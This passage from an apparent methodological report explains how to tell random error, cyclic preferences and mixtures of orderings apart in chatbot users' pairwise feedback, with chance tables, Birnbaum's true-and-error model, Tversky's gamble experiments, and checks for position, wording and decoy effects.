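Ties for the nearest ordering can occur when there is one choice per menu, although Apesteguia and Ballester prove that they almost never occur when the frequencies of a person's choices can take any value. Ties are common in small tests. With five responses, 480 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers are one reversal from an ordering, and a quarter of those 480 have three nearest orderings, as User 2's answers do. The analyst should therefore list every nearest ordering, because software that returns only one may hide that the top response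 is undecided.

Neither user's choices can be distinguished from coin flips. The table gives the chance that a coin flipper does at least as well as each result.

| Result | Five responses | Six responses | Seven responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circular triads | 11.7% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 or fewer | 23% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| 2 or fewer | 47% | 12% | 1.7% |
| 3 or fewer | 70% | 21% | 3.3% |
| At most one reversal from an ordering | 59% | 18% | 3.0% |

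Someone who compared five responses by flipping a coin would have as few circular triads as User 1, or fewer, 70% of the time, and as few as User 2, or fewer, 23% of the time. On Amidei's chance-corrected scale, User 2 scores 0.6 and User 1 scores −0.2, slightly worse than the average coin flipper. With six responses, a coin flipper has just over a 5% chance of doing as well as a user with a single circular triad. With seven responses, which require 21 comparisons, a user can have three circular triads and still be clearly different from a coin flipper. Seven is therefore the better choice for an analyst who expects users to make occasional mistakes.

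*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) provides confidence intervals for the coefficient of consistence. They rely on theory for large numbers of items, so exact chances like these are better for five to seven responses.

### What a cycle count misses

User 1 has more circular triads than User 2 because A and E are further apart in the ordering than A and C. Reversing one choice between two responses k places apart creates k − 1 circular triads. Reversing a choice between neighbors creates none, because the choices still fit an ordering, with those two responses swapped.

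*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a more extreme example with items numbered from 0 to 101. In both of its cases, a person prefers the larger number in every pair except one. If the person prefers 0 to 2, there is one circular triad. If the person instead prefers 0 to 101, there are 100, because each number from 1 to 100 forms a cycle with 0 and 101. In either case, reversing that one preference would produce an ordering. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that finding no cycles indicates transitivity, but they argue that it is unclear how a positive count relates to how close someone is to being transitive.

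Dividing by the largest possible count almost removes the difference in their 102-item example, where the coefficients of consistence are 0.99998 and 0.998. The problem is much worse in small tests, as the gap between 0.4 and 0.8 shows, and a chatbot user would only have time for small tests.

Two users with the same number of circular triads can also need different numbers of reversals. Suppose User 3 follows the ordering A, B, C, D, E except for picking C over A and E over C. User 3 has three circular triads and a coefficient of 0.4, just like User 1. But the cycle among A, B and C shares no comparison with the cycle among C, D and E, so User 3 needs two reversals, while User 1 needs only one. Five orderings tie for nearest to User 3's choices, with A first in three, B first in one and C first in one.

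Apesteguia and Ballester found a similar case in real data. One participant in the experiment with 11 menus had one of the highest numbers of contradictory pairs of choices, but correcting two mild mistakes removed every contradiction.

Still, reversals between distant items arguably deserve more weight. If a user's scores for the five responses are one unit apart, the Bradley–Terry model gives a 12% chance of picking C over A and only a 2% chance of picking E over A. User 1's odd choice is therefore harder to explain as a close call. But if the user clicked the wrong button, the distance between the responses would not matter. The analyst should report both the number of reversals and the number of circular triads, because they measure different things.

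Neither number measures whether the user would give the same answers again. Pokharel and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary judges. One invents a random ordering on each run and follows it perfectly, so its coefficient is 1 even though its rankings change between runs. The other has a low coefficient because its choices contain cycles, but it reports the same cycles and the same final ranking every time.

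They found a similar split when they had three language models choose which of two people should get housing help or emergency care first. Llama models always had the highest coefficient, while Qwen models produced the most similar rankings across runs. A user's coefficient likewise needs to be read alongside their answers to repeated comparisons.

### Why indices based on prices do not carry over

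Economists often measure consistency in money. In PrefGraph's *Axiomatic Consistency Tests*, a purchase reveals a preference for the purchased bundle over any other that would have cost the same or less at that day's prices. The difference in cost between the two bundles also serves as the size of the choice.

Suppose a shopper spends $10 on x when y costs $9, and on another day spends $10 on y when x costs $8. These choices contradict each other. Afriat's efficiency index measures how much of every budget must be ignored to remove the contradiction. If the analyst counts only options that cost less than $9, the first choice no longer reveals a preference for x over y, because y cost $9. Only the second choice's preference for y over x remains, so the contradiction is gone. The shopper is 90% efficient because the $9 cutoff is 90% of the $10 budget.

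The money pump index measures how much a trader could earn from the same contradiction. The trader could buy y for $9 on the first day and x for $8 on the second, and sell each to the shopper for the $10 they were willing to pay. The trader would make a profit of $3 on the shopper's $20 of spending.

A chatbot user pays the same for either response, usually nothing, so imagining a slightly smaller budget makes neither one unaffordable. The analyst can only keep the comparison or discard it completely.

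If every contradiction is given the same size, the price-based indices reduce to measures the analyst already has. Afriat's index gives a user with one cycle the same score as a user with many. The money pump index becomes little more than a count of cycles, with the same problems. Hal Varian's 1990 refinement of Afriat's index allows a different adjustment for each choice, and Apesteguia and Ballester show that it becomes the Houtman–Maks index when every adjustment has size 1.

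Even when prices exist, they may be a poor guide to how serious a mistake is. Lu and Netzer point out that Afriat's and Varian's indices depend on the monetary structure of the choice, which need not match the person's true preferences. For example, choosing an expensive second choice over a cheap favorite could look worse than choosing a less expensive option the person hardly likes.

### Using stated strength instead of prices

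Many feedback forms ask users how much better one response is than another. These answers could replace prices as the measure of how much each choice counts. A general version of Apesteguia and Ballester's index allows for this kind of information by attaching a weight to each contradiction. The nearest ordering is then the one whose contradicted choices have the smallest total weight.

This could give User 2 a single nearest ordering. Suppose the user says A is much better than B, B is better than C, and C is only slightly better than A. If these preferences have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the change with the lowest total weight is to reverse the preference for C over A, which leaves A, B, C, D, E as the only nearest ordering.

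But the result can depend on the weights the analyst chooses. Suppose User 1 rates E much better than A, and in every other comparison rates the preferred response slightly better. The analyst gives each "slightly better" a weight of 1. Any ordering that keeps E above A must contradict at least three slight preferences, which have a total weight of 3. If "much better" has a weight of 2, the nearest ordering is still A, B, C, D, E. If it has a weight of 4, four other orderings tie for nearest, and none of them puts A first. Nothing fixes how many slight preferences equal one strong preference, whereas a dollar is worth the same in every purchase on a shopper's record.

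An analyst can avoid choosing numbers by adapting Afriat's index, which depends only on how contradictions rank by size. The analyst deletes the "slightly better" choices and searches the remaining graph for cycles. If there are any, the analyst deletes the next grade too, and repeats this until no cycles remain. The score is the strongest grade that had to be deleted. User 2's cycle disappears at the first step, while a cycle made entirely of "much better" choices would remain until the last step.

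This method has two weaknesses. Deleting choices leaves fewer arrows, so someone choosing by coin flip would pass more easily, and the analyst has to recalculate the chance of passing. The score also depends only on how strong the contradictions are, not how many there are. One participant in Apesteguia and Ballester's data looked fairly consistent on Afriat's index, with an adjustment of only 12.5%. But making that participant's choices consistent required discarding three of the 11, and their swaps index was 6/11, one of the highest in the experiment.

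Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, presents models for comparisons answered on a graded scale, such as a moderate preference, a mild preference or none. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for making decisions with several criteria, people instead say how many times better one option is than another. If they say A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, then to be consistent they should say A is six times as good as C. Someone who says four times still has a clear ordering, but an index designed for such numbers would record an inconsistency. An analyst who wants to know whether a user has an ordering should therefore test the direction of the choices first, and use stated strength only to judge how serious any cycles are.

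A user also loses nothing by clicking "much better" when they care little about the difference, whereas a shopper who chooses inconsistently loses money. Before relying on these stated strengths, the analyst can check them against the repeated comparisons. If they reflect how much the user cares, the user should reverse "much better" choices less often than "slightly better" ones.

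## Telling random error from cyclic preference and from several orderings

Random error, a cyclic preference, and switching between several orderings can all produce cycles, so counting cycles can't tell them apart. Repeating comparisons can help, because the three should differ in how often the user gives the same answer again.

### One ordering with random errors

Suppose a user ranks three responses A, B, C and has the same chance, e, of picking the less preferred response in any comparison. This chance is the user's error rate. The choices can form a circular triad in two ways. The user may choose correctly between A and B and between B and C but slip on A against C, which has probability (1 − e)²e. Or the user may slip on the first two pairs and correctly choose A over C, which has probability e²(1 − e). Adding these gives

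P(circular triad) = (1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

If the user answers the same comparison twice, the answers disagree when exactly one of them is a slip:

P(disagreement) = 2e(1 − e)

If a user makes random errors at the same rate on every pair, circular triads should be half as common as reversals of repeated pairs. A user with an error rate of 10% should reverse 18% of repeated pairs and produce circular triads 9% of the time. If 25% of the triads are circular at that reversal rate, equal random errors are not a good explanation.

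Unequal error rates might still explain an excess of cycles. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes a person with one fixed ordering who errs 10% of the time on A against B and on B against C, but 30% of the time on A against C. This person's triads are circular 25% of the time, while the equal-error rule predicts only 13%, half the average disagreement rate. A chatbot user could be like this if A and C differ in so many ways that they are hard to compare. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two responses furthest apart are instead the easiest to compare, so it predicts fewer cycles than the equal-error rule. An excess of cycles is therefore a reason to measure each pair's error rate separately before concluding that the user has no ordering.

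*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides a rough error rate for chatbot responses. Ten participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later. Of 75 pairs in which they had first picked a winner, they picked the same one again in 51, a repeat agreement of 68.0%. If d is the disagreement rate, the error rate is

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

With d = 0.32, this gives an error rate of 20%. When participants had first called one response much better, repeat agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46 pairs), which implies an error rate of about 15%. When they had called it slightly better, agreement was 58.6% (17 of 29), which implies about 29%. Stated strength may therefore help predict the error rate, but with so few pairs a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

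Even the overall error rate is uncertain, since sampling error alone would allow anything from 13% to 32%. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which lowers repeat agreement without being a reversal. Some may also have changed their minds over the three days.

A 20% error rate is equivalent to guessing on 40% of comparisons and answering the rest correctly. A user who has an ordering of six responses but makes errors at this rate would avoid cycles only 14% of the time when comparing all 15 pairs.

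Repeat agreement also affects how to judge a personalized model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its reward model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the participants' own consistency of 73.9%, but a model can exceed repeat agreement. Two answers from a person can disagree because of an error in either one, whereas a model that knew the person's true preferences would be wrong only when the recorded choice was an error. If 15% of choices were errors, such a model would match the other 85%. This limit would be lower if error rates varied between pairs, but never lower than the repeat agreement.

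### How many repeats a test needs

Repeated pairs are much better than triads for telling a user with an ordering from a coin flipper. A user with a 20% error rate produces circular triads 16% of the time, compared with 25% for a coin flipper. The same user gives the same answer to a repeated pair 68% of the time, compared with 50%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual approximation gives

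n = (1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the coin flipper's rate and p₁ is the user's. With p₀ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.16, the analyst needs about 130 independent triads, or 390 comparisons. With p₀ = 0.50 and p₁ = 0.68, the analyst needs about 46 repeated pairs, or 92 comparisons including the first showings. The three repeats in the minimal design help spot a user who answers carelessly, but they are far too few to estimate an error rate.

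However, a user with a stable cycle also passes this test. Someone who truly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and errs 20% of the time, still repeats 68% of their answers. The number of circular triads reveals the cycle. The user's three answers form the original cycle if they make no errors and the reverse cycle if they make three, so the probability of a circular triad is (1 − e)³ + e³, or 52%.

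To test a suspicious triad, the analyst can show the user its three pairs nine more times and call the triad cyclic if at least four of the nine rounds form a cycle. The analyst should count only the new answers, because the old ones prompted the test. With a 20% error rate, a user with an ordering would reach that threshold 4% of the time, and a user with a stable cycle would reach it 78% of the time. A user who answers at random would reach it 17% of the time, so the analyst should first rule out guessing by checking how often the user gives the same answer to a repeated pair.

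### Separating errors from changes of preference

These calculations use one error rate for every pair and assume that the user's preferences never change. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum developed the true-and-error model to avoid both assumptions. It gives each pair its own error rate and assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed during a short session but may change between sessions. The person sees each pair twice in every session, with other questions in between, so any disagreement between the two answers counts as an error.

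Let p be the share of sessions in which the user truly prefers A to B. Then

P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(B both times) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e)

Suppose a user compares A and B twice in each of 100 sessions, and picks A twice in 61 sessions, B twice in 21, and one of each in 18. The 18 disagreements imply an error rate of 10%, and the other sessions then imply that the user preferred A in 75% of sessions. Overall, the user picked A 70% of the time. Someone who always preferred A but had an error rate of 30% would have the same overall rate, so an analyst could not tell the two users apart by that rate alone, but the second user would pick one of each in 42 sessions instead of 18.

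There are eight possible sets of true preferences among three responses, of which six are orderings and two are cycles. Showing each of the three pairs twice can produce 64 combinations of answers. The analyst uses the frequencies of these combinations to estimate the three error rates and how often the person holds each set of preferences. The analyst then fits the model again with the two cycles ruled out. If the fit becomes significantly worse, the person probably had cyclic preferences in at least some sessions.

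Birnbaum's person with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% would pass this test, given enough data. Although a quarter of this person's triads are circular, the same cycle appears twice in only 6% of sessions. The person also gives two different answers about A and C in 42% of sessions, which shows the high error rate on that pair.

Birnbaum used the model to study 22 students choosing between gambles that each had three equally likely prizes. The students saw every pair twice in each of 30 short sessions and finished all the sessions within two hours. Within a session, the median student made the same choice both times for 90% of pairs, implying an error rate of about 5%. Seven students showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time, and 14 appeared to change their preferences during the study. One student's choices mostly followed an ordering at first, then became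 cyclic and perfectly consistent in the last eight sessions. The model fit this student and two others poorly, probably in part because their preferences were changing, but the run of identical cycles would be hard to explain as random error.

### One person with several orderings

A person can also produce a lasting pattern of cyclic choices without having a cyclic preference. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a student, Jim, who lets his advisor choose where to meet. In 30 choices between each pair of places, she picks the alumni center (A) over the library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Jim doubts her rationality and considers switching to Bob's advisor, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70%.

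But Jim's advisor chooses the place closest to where she has just taught. Her ordering is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Each ordering is transitive, and two of the three favor each of her majority choices (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

A chatbot user whose ranking of three responses, A, B and C, depends on their purpose could produce the same choice rates. This would happen if the user had three equally common purposes, each with a different one of these orderings.

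Bob's advisor could not be choosing this way. If he is closer to A than to B on 90% of occasions, and closer to B than to C on 90%, then both must be true on at least 80% of occasions. On all of those occasions he is closer to A than to C, so he should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The same reasoning gives the triangle inequality, which every mixture of orderings meets:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

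For Jim's advisor the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. For Bob's advisor it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is over the limit.

Jim was using a different condition, weak stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least half the time if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines both this condition and strong stochastic transitivity, under which A must in that case beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model meets the strong version because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* places the model in a still narrower class, linear stochastic transitivity.

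The weak condition and the triangle inequality can give opposite results.

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry user with scores 2, 1, 0 | 73% | 73% | 88% | Met | Met |
| Jim's advisor | 67% | 67% | 33% | Violated | Met |
| Bob's advisor | 90% | 90% | 70% | Met | Violated |
| Stable cycle, 20% errors | 80% | 80% | 20% | Violated | Violated |
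| Stable cycle, 40% errors | 60% | 60% | 40% | Violated | Met |
| Coin flipper | 50% | 50% | 50% | Met | Met |

A violation of weak stochastic transitivity is evidence against a single ordering with random errors, as long as no error rate exceeds 50%. A mixture of orderings can also cause a violation, so it is not evidence of cyclic preference. Any mixture of orderings satisfies the triangle inequality, but so does a stable cycle when the error rate is above one third. A user who answers by flipping a coin satisfies both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, so satisfying them does not show that a user has any preferences.

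The triangle inequality also doesn't account for random error. Bob's advisor has the same choice rates as Birnbaum's person with one ordering and error rates of 10%, 10% and 30%, so he may also have one ordering and find A and C hard to compare. For a person with one ordering, errors violate the inequality only if the error rate on A against C is larger than the other two combined. If errors are equally likely on every pair, they can't cause a violation, even for a person with several orderings.

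With more than five responses, the triangle inequality is necessary but not sufficient. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, reports that a complete test needs 910 inequalities for six responses and 87,472 for seven. Instead of listing them, an analyst can have a computer check whether any weighting of the possible orderings (720 for six responses) reproduces the user's choice rates.

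### What experiments with gambles found

The best-known evidence for cyclic preferences in individuals comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the one before. In a later replication, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the odds and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better odds when the difference was large. Such a person would prefer each gamble to the next one in the series, but the last to the first. A chatbot user could similarly ignore small differences in length and choose the more detailed response, but choose the shorter one when the difference was large.

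*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky gave 18 volunteers a pretest and kept the eight whose answers leaned toward this pattern. Those eight then chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times, over five weekly sessions with other gambles mixed in. Tversky concluded that five of the eight significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

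His statistical test was wrong, however. Standard tests don't work when a hypothesis consists of inequalities and the best-fitting rates lie on the edge of what it allows. Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found only one significant violation. Ranyard and colleagues used more accurate methods and found three.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequalities on the same data. Six of the eight participants had choice rates that violated at least one inequality, but only one participant's violations were statistically significant. One participant violated six inequalities, all by small amounts that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Another violated only one, but the evidence of a real violation was slightly stronger (p = 0.20). Counting violated inequalities can therefore mislead an analyst, as counting cycles can.

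They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. On Tversky's gambles, only four students had choice rates outside the limits, and only one of them significantly so. The same student was the only significant case in a second set of gambles, and a third set, with prizes such as movie rentals, had none. In simulations, the test rejected mixtures of orderings for 77% of randomly drawn choice rates that violated them, so low power is not an obvious explanation for the scarcity of significant violations.

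Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for Tversky's cycles was weak but objected to the new method, partly because choice rates discard the pattern of answers within each session. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 sessions, and has the opposite cycle in 34. The choice rates are 66%, 66% and 34%, almost the same as those of Jim's advisor, and they meet the triangle inequality even though the person never had an ordering. The student whose choices became perfectly cyclic in the 2021 experiment also met the triangle inequality in all four sets of gambles.

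Birnbaum also disputed the assumption that a person's answers are independent of each other. In Regenwetter and colleagues' data, 15 of the 18 students gave less similar answers the further apart two rounds were. This would be unlikely if the students had picked a new ordering at random for each choice, but it makes sense if their preferences changed gradually. A mixture of orderings with no errors also can't account for simple misjudgments, such as lifting two gold coins and thinking the lighter one is heavier.

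Error models have problems too. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* points out that if a person has a fixed preference but picks each option about half the time, their error rate must be implausibly high. Birnbaum's model can attribute this to changing preferences, but only by analyzing patterns of answers, which takes much more data. With five gambles, a round of ten comparisons has 1,024 possible patterns, while an analysis of choice rates estimates only ten numbers. Birnbaum's approach makes better use of repeated answers but is practical for only a few responses at a time.

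Later studies found more evidence of cycles. Ranyard and colleagues summarize analyses of four replications of Tversky's experiment. These analyses found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity in over 20% of participants, and against the triangle inequality in about a quarter. The threshold for "strong" was fairly low, since the data only had to be about three times more likely under a model without the restriction.

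Butler and Pogrebna designed gambles to produce cycles, each with three equally likely prizes. In 11 sets of three gambles, 100 people chose between every pair twice. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) found that 26 people formed the same cycle both times in one set. The model estimated that 51% truly had that cyclic preference, though it fit this set poorly. Across all 11 sets, the estimate for this direction of cycle averaged 18%. But when Birnbaum used the same prize amounts in the 2021 experiment, the estimate for the set that had produced 51% was only 2%.

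Some people therefore seem to have cyclic preferences between options that researchers designed to produce them, but the share varies widely between studies.

### Estimating several orderings from choices

If a user has several orderings, a developer might want to know what they are. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, extend the Bradley–Terry model for this purpose. In their model, the chooser first selects one of several sets of scores at random, where set k has probability π_k. The chooser then guesses with probability α_k, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula for that set:

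P(A over B, using set k) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(r_k(A) − r_k(B)))

In this formula, e is the base of natural logarithms, not the error rate. The guessing term keeps the error rate above zero, however far apart two scores are. If α_k is 0.4, for example, the error rate can't fall below 20%.

Chawla and colleagues applied the model to the choices of seven language models in four tasks, which covered jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the language models compared every pair repeatedly, with different wordings and in both orders. To check whether several sets of scores were needed, the researchers hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. Up to five sets predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single set in most cases. The improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and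 half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

They also fitted human answers to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about which people a self-driving car should sacrifice, and found three sets of scores with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The set with the largest weight favored saving children and pregnant women, while the second favored people such as doctors and executives. They summarize the weights π_k as an effective number of sets, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), which is 2.57. Because the answers came from many people, three groups with one ordering each could produce the same result, so it is not evidence that any individual has several orderings.

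Before fitting this model, Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single set of scores could explain the language models' choices. They state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and in nearly all cases they found significantly more violations than such models would produce. Their statement is correct for the models they describe, in which each item has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, but not for random utility models in general. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* cites a 1960 proof that, if the utilities can vary together in any way, these models produce exactly the same choice rates as mixtures of orderings. The choices of Jim's advisor fit such a model and violate even weak stochastic transitivity.

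The test also doesn't rule out a single ordering with unequal errors. Birnbaum's person with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% picks A over C only 70% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't separate correlated noise from multiple orderings. The better predictions are therefore stronger evidence for several orderings than the violations are, but they don't prove the orderings exist either.

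Even a real second ordering may not reflect a second set of values. When comparing city populations, one language model ranked Denver third in two sets of scores, with a combined weight of 41%, and forty-first in its main set. Denver is the nineteenth largest US city, so both ranks are wrong. A chatbot user might likewise have two orderings because they sometimes misunderstand a response.

Individual users provide far too little feedback to fit this model. With six responses, fitting two sets of scores requires estimating 13 numbers: five score gaps and a guessing rate for each set, plus the weight of one set. The minimal design has only 15 pairs and repeats three of them, so the model might fit very well just because it is so flexible.

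### Telling the explanations apart for one user

An analyst can look for signs of a user's orderings even though estimating them may be unrealistic. Suppose a user sees the three pairs of a triad twice in each session and has a 20% error rate. The table shows what to expect if the user has one ordering, the three orderings of Jim's advisor in equal shares, or a stable cycle. The last row is for someone who chooses by flipping a coin.

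| Explanation | Same answer again in one session | Same answer in another session | Circular triads | Same cycle twice in one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering | 68% | 68% | 16% | 1.7% |
| Three orderings, switching between sessions | 68% | 52% | 16% | 1.7% |
| Three orderings, switching at every choice | 52% | 52% | 28% | 5.1% |
| Stable cycle | 68% | 68% | 52% | 26% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 25% | 3.1% |

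A stable cycle is the easiest to recognize because the same cycle recurs. If the user switches orderings between sessions, their answers agree much more within a session than across sessions. Detecting that difference takes about 110 pairs repeated within sessions and 110 repeated across sessions if the error rate is 20%, but only about 16 of each if it is 5%. Choosing responses that differ clearly could therefore help more than adding sessions, because it should lower the error rate.

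A user who switches between orderings at every choice is almost indistinguishable from one who chooses at random. Telling 52% agreement between repeated choices from the 50% expected by chance would take nearly 4,000 repeated pairs. Recording the user's purpose at each choice would be far more useful, because it could show which ordering they were using.

The minimal design can't make these comparisons without a follow-up. It shows each response only once per session, so the three pairs of any triad always fall in different sessions. A user who switches orderings between sessions would produce circular triads 28% of the time instead of 16%. Each repeat also comes in a later session, so a disagreement could be either an error or a changed preference. In the follow-up, the analyst should show all three pairs of a triad in one session, then repeat them later in that session with the positions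 swapped and other questions in between. This takes six comparisons per session.

If users also say how strongly they prefer one response to another, the analyst may need fewer comparisons. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests for cyclic patterns in comparisons that record the strength of each preference. They report that these tests have substantially more power than Kendall and Babington Smith's test, which uses only the direction of each choice.

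When none of these tests finds a problem, the analyst still can't conclude that the user has an ordering. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to reject transitivity may only mean that the data are too weak. Toyoda's test uses a violation of weak stochastic transitivity as its null hypothesis, and accepts transitivity only if the data contradict that hypothesis. The test has to exclude every possible cycle, so a near-tie in one pair can prevent it from accepting transitivity.

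Toyoda's simulations used 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, but an easy case needs fewer. If a user ranks three responses and has a 20% error rate on every pair, about 20 repeats of each pair give the test an 80% chance of confirming transitivity at the 5% level. The user would have to make 60 pairwise choices among three responses to a single prompt.

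## Checking for effects of wording, position and context

When a user answers a repeated comparison differently, the repeat alone doesn't show why. An analyst can learn more by changing one thing that shouldn't affect the answer, such as which response appears on the left. A user who prefers one response should still choose it after that change.

Users also change their answers when the comparison stays the same. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants picked the same response again only 68% of the time. Each check therefore needs a control that repeats some comparisons unchanged. The evidence for an effect is the difference between the rates of agreement on changed and unchanged comparisons.

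### What an unstable answer can mean

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses sixty years of survey research to distinguish several causes of unstable answers. One is the non-attitude, an answer given by someone who has no opinion on the question. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

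Another cause is the constructed preference, which a person forms only when asked, as the psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995. For example, people may choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference reflects something the person cares about, but a different question might have brought other concerns to mind.

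The table shows how often four kinds of user would give the same answer twice. The first two have a 20% error rate, and rewording the question reverses the second user's preference on half of the pairs.

| User | Repeated unchanged | Positions swapped | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Preference depends on wording | 68% | 68% | 50% |
| No preference, picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
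| No preference, always picks the left | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A user who always picks the output on the left will look perfectly reliable if repeated comparisons keep the same positions. The minimal design swaps positions in all three of its repeats, so an analyst who wants to run these checks should add some repeats that keep the original positions.

### Swapping positions

The first check is to count how often the user picks the response on each side. If the software places responses at random, a user who judges only their content will pick the left one about half the time, and will pick the same side at least 12 times in 15 comparisons only 3.5% of the time. Using 12 as the threshold mainly catches severe carelessness. It would detect 46% of users who click left without reading on half of the comparisons, but only 9% of those who do so on a fifth of them.

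Showing pairs in both orders helps separate a side bias from indecision. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of AI judges, measures how often the judge keeps its verdict after a swap and how many of the changed verdicts favor the response shown first. Suppose a user sees 20 pairs in both orders and changes their answer on eight. If they picked the left response both times on four of those pairs and the right both times on the other four, they were probably undecided. If they picked the left response both times on all eight, they probably have a side bias, because an undecided user would pick the same side on all eight less than 1% of the time.

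The AI judges that changed more verdicts after a swap also violated transitivity more, with a correlation of 0.93. If people behave similarly, swapped pairs could give an early sign of how transitive a user's choices will be.

Unlike AI judges, people may remember their first answer when they see the same pair in reverse order. *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation quality, did not include a swap test on human annotators for this reason. Qiu and colleagues showed annotators some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay, and the annotators gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question. However, they were rating how similar the two responses were, not which they preferred.

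Position can strongly affect choices when people have little other basis for choosing. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Asking users to explain their choices therefore can't replace swapping the positions of the outputs.

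The effect seems smaller for chatbot responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favored the second response by 5.1 percentage points, possibly because stronger models had written more of the second responses. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly varied the order themselves and found that people rated the second response about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Detecting a five-point bias in one user would take over 2,000 choices. Randomizing the positions keeps a bias that small from consistently favoring any response, so the analyst doesn't need to measure it.

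### Rewording the question

To check for effects of wording, the analyst keeps the two responses the same and rewords either the prompt or the question about them. The rewording must keep the judgment the same, because if the two versions mean different things to the user, a changed answer may be reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. They reject the pair "accurate" and "accurate and complete" because the second adds a criterion. They also accept "harmful" and "dangerous", which is more doubtful, since a cruel remark can be harmful without being dangerous.

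Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items between the two showings of each. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. If a user gives the same answer 68% of the time, the true rate could be from about 48% to 88%. If rewording lowers agreement from 68% to 50%, an analyst needs about 90 reworded pairs and 90 unchanged ones to detect the drop reliably. If the user's error rate were 5%, about 15 of each would be enough.

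An alternative that requires no additional choices is to give each user one wording at random and compare the groups. This can show that a wording affects people on average, which is a reason to stop using it or to keep it fixed, but it can't identify which users are sensitive to it. It can also miss an effect that pushes some users one way and others the opposite way.

### Adding a third response

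A user's choice between two responses can also depend on what else is on the screen. In 1982, Joel Huber and colleagues described the attraction effect. They asked people to choose between two products, then added a third, called a decoy, that was worse in every respect than one of the originals but not the other. Nobody has a reason to pick the decoy, but adding it tends to draw people toward the product that is better than it in every respect. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) uses the same design to test language models.

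Among the explanations of compound interest, the two-sentence summary (A) is briefer but less detailed than the worked example (B). A suitable decoy is a longer version of B with a step missing, which is worse than B on both brevity and detail but still more detailed than A.

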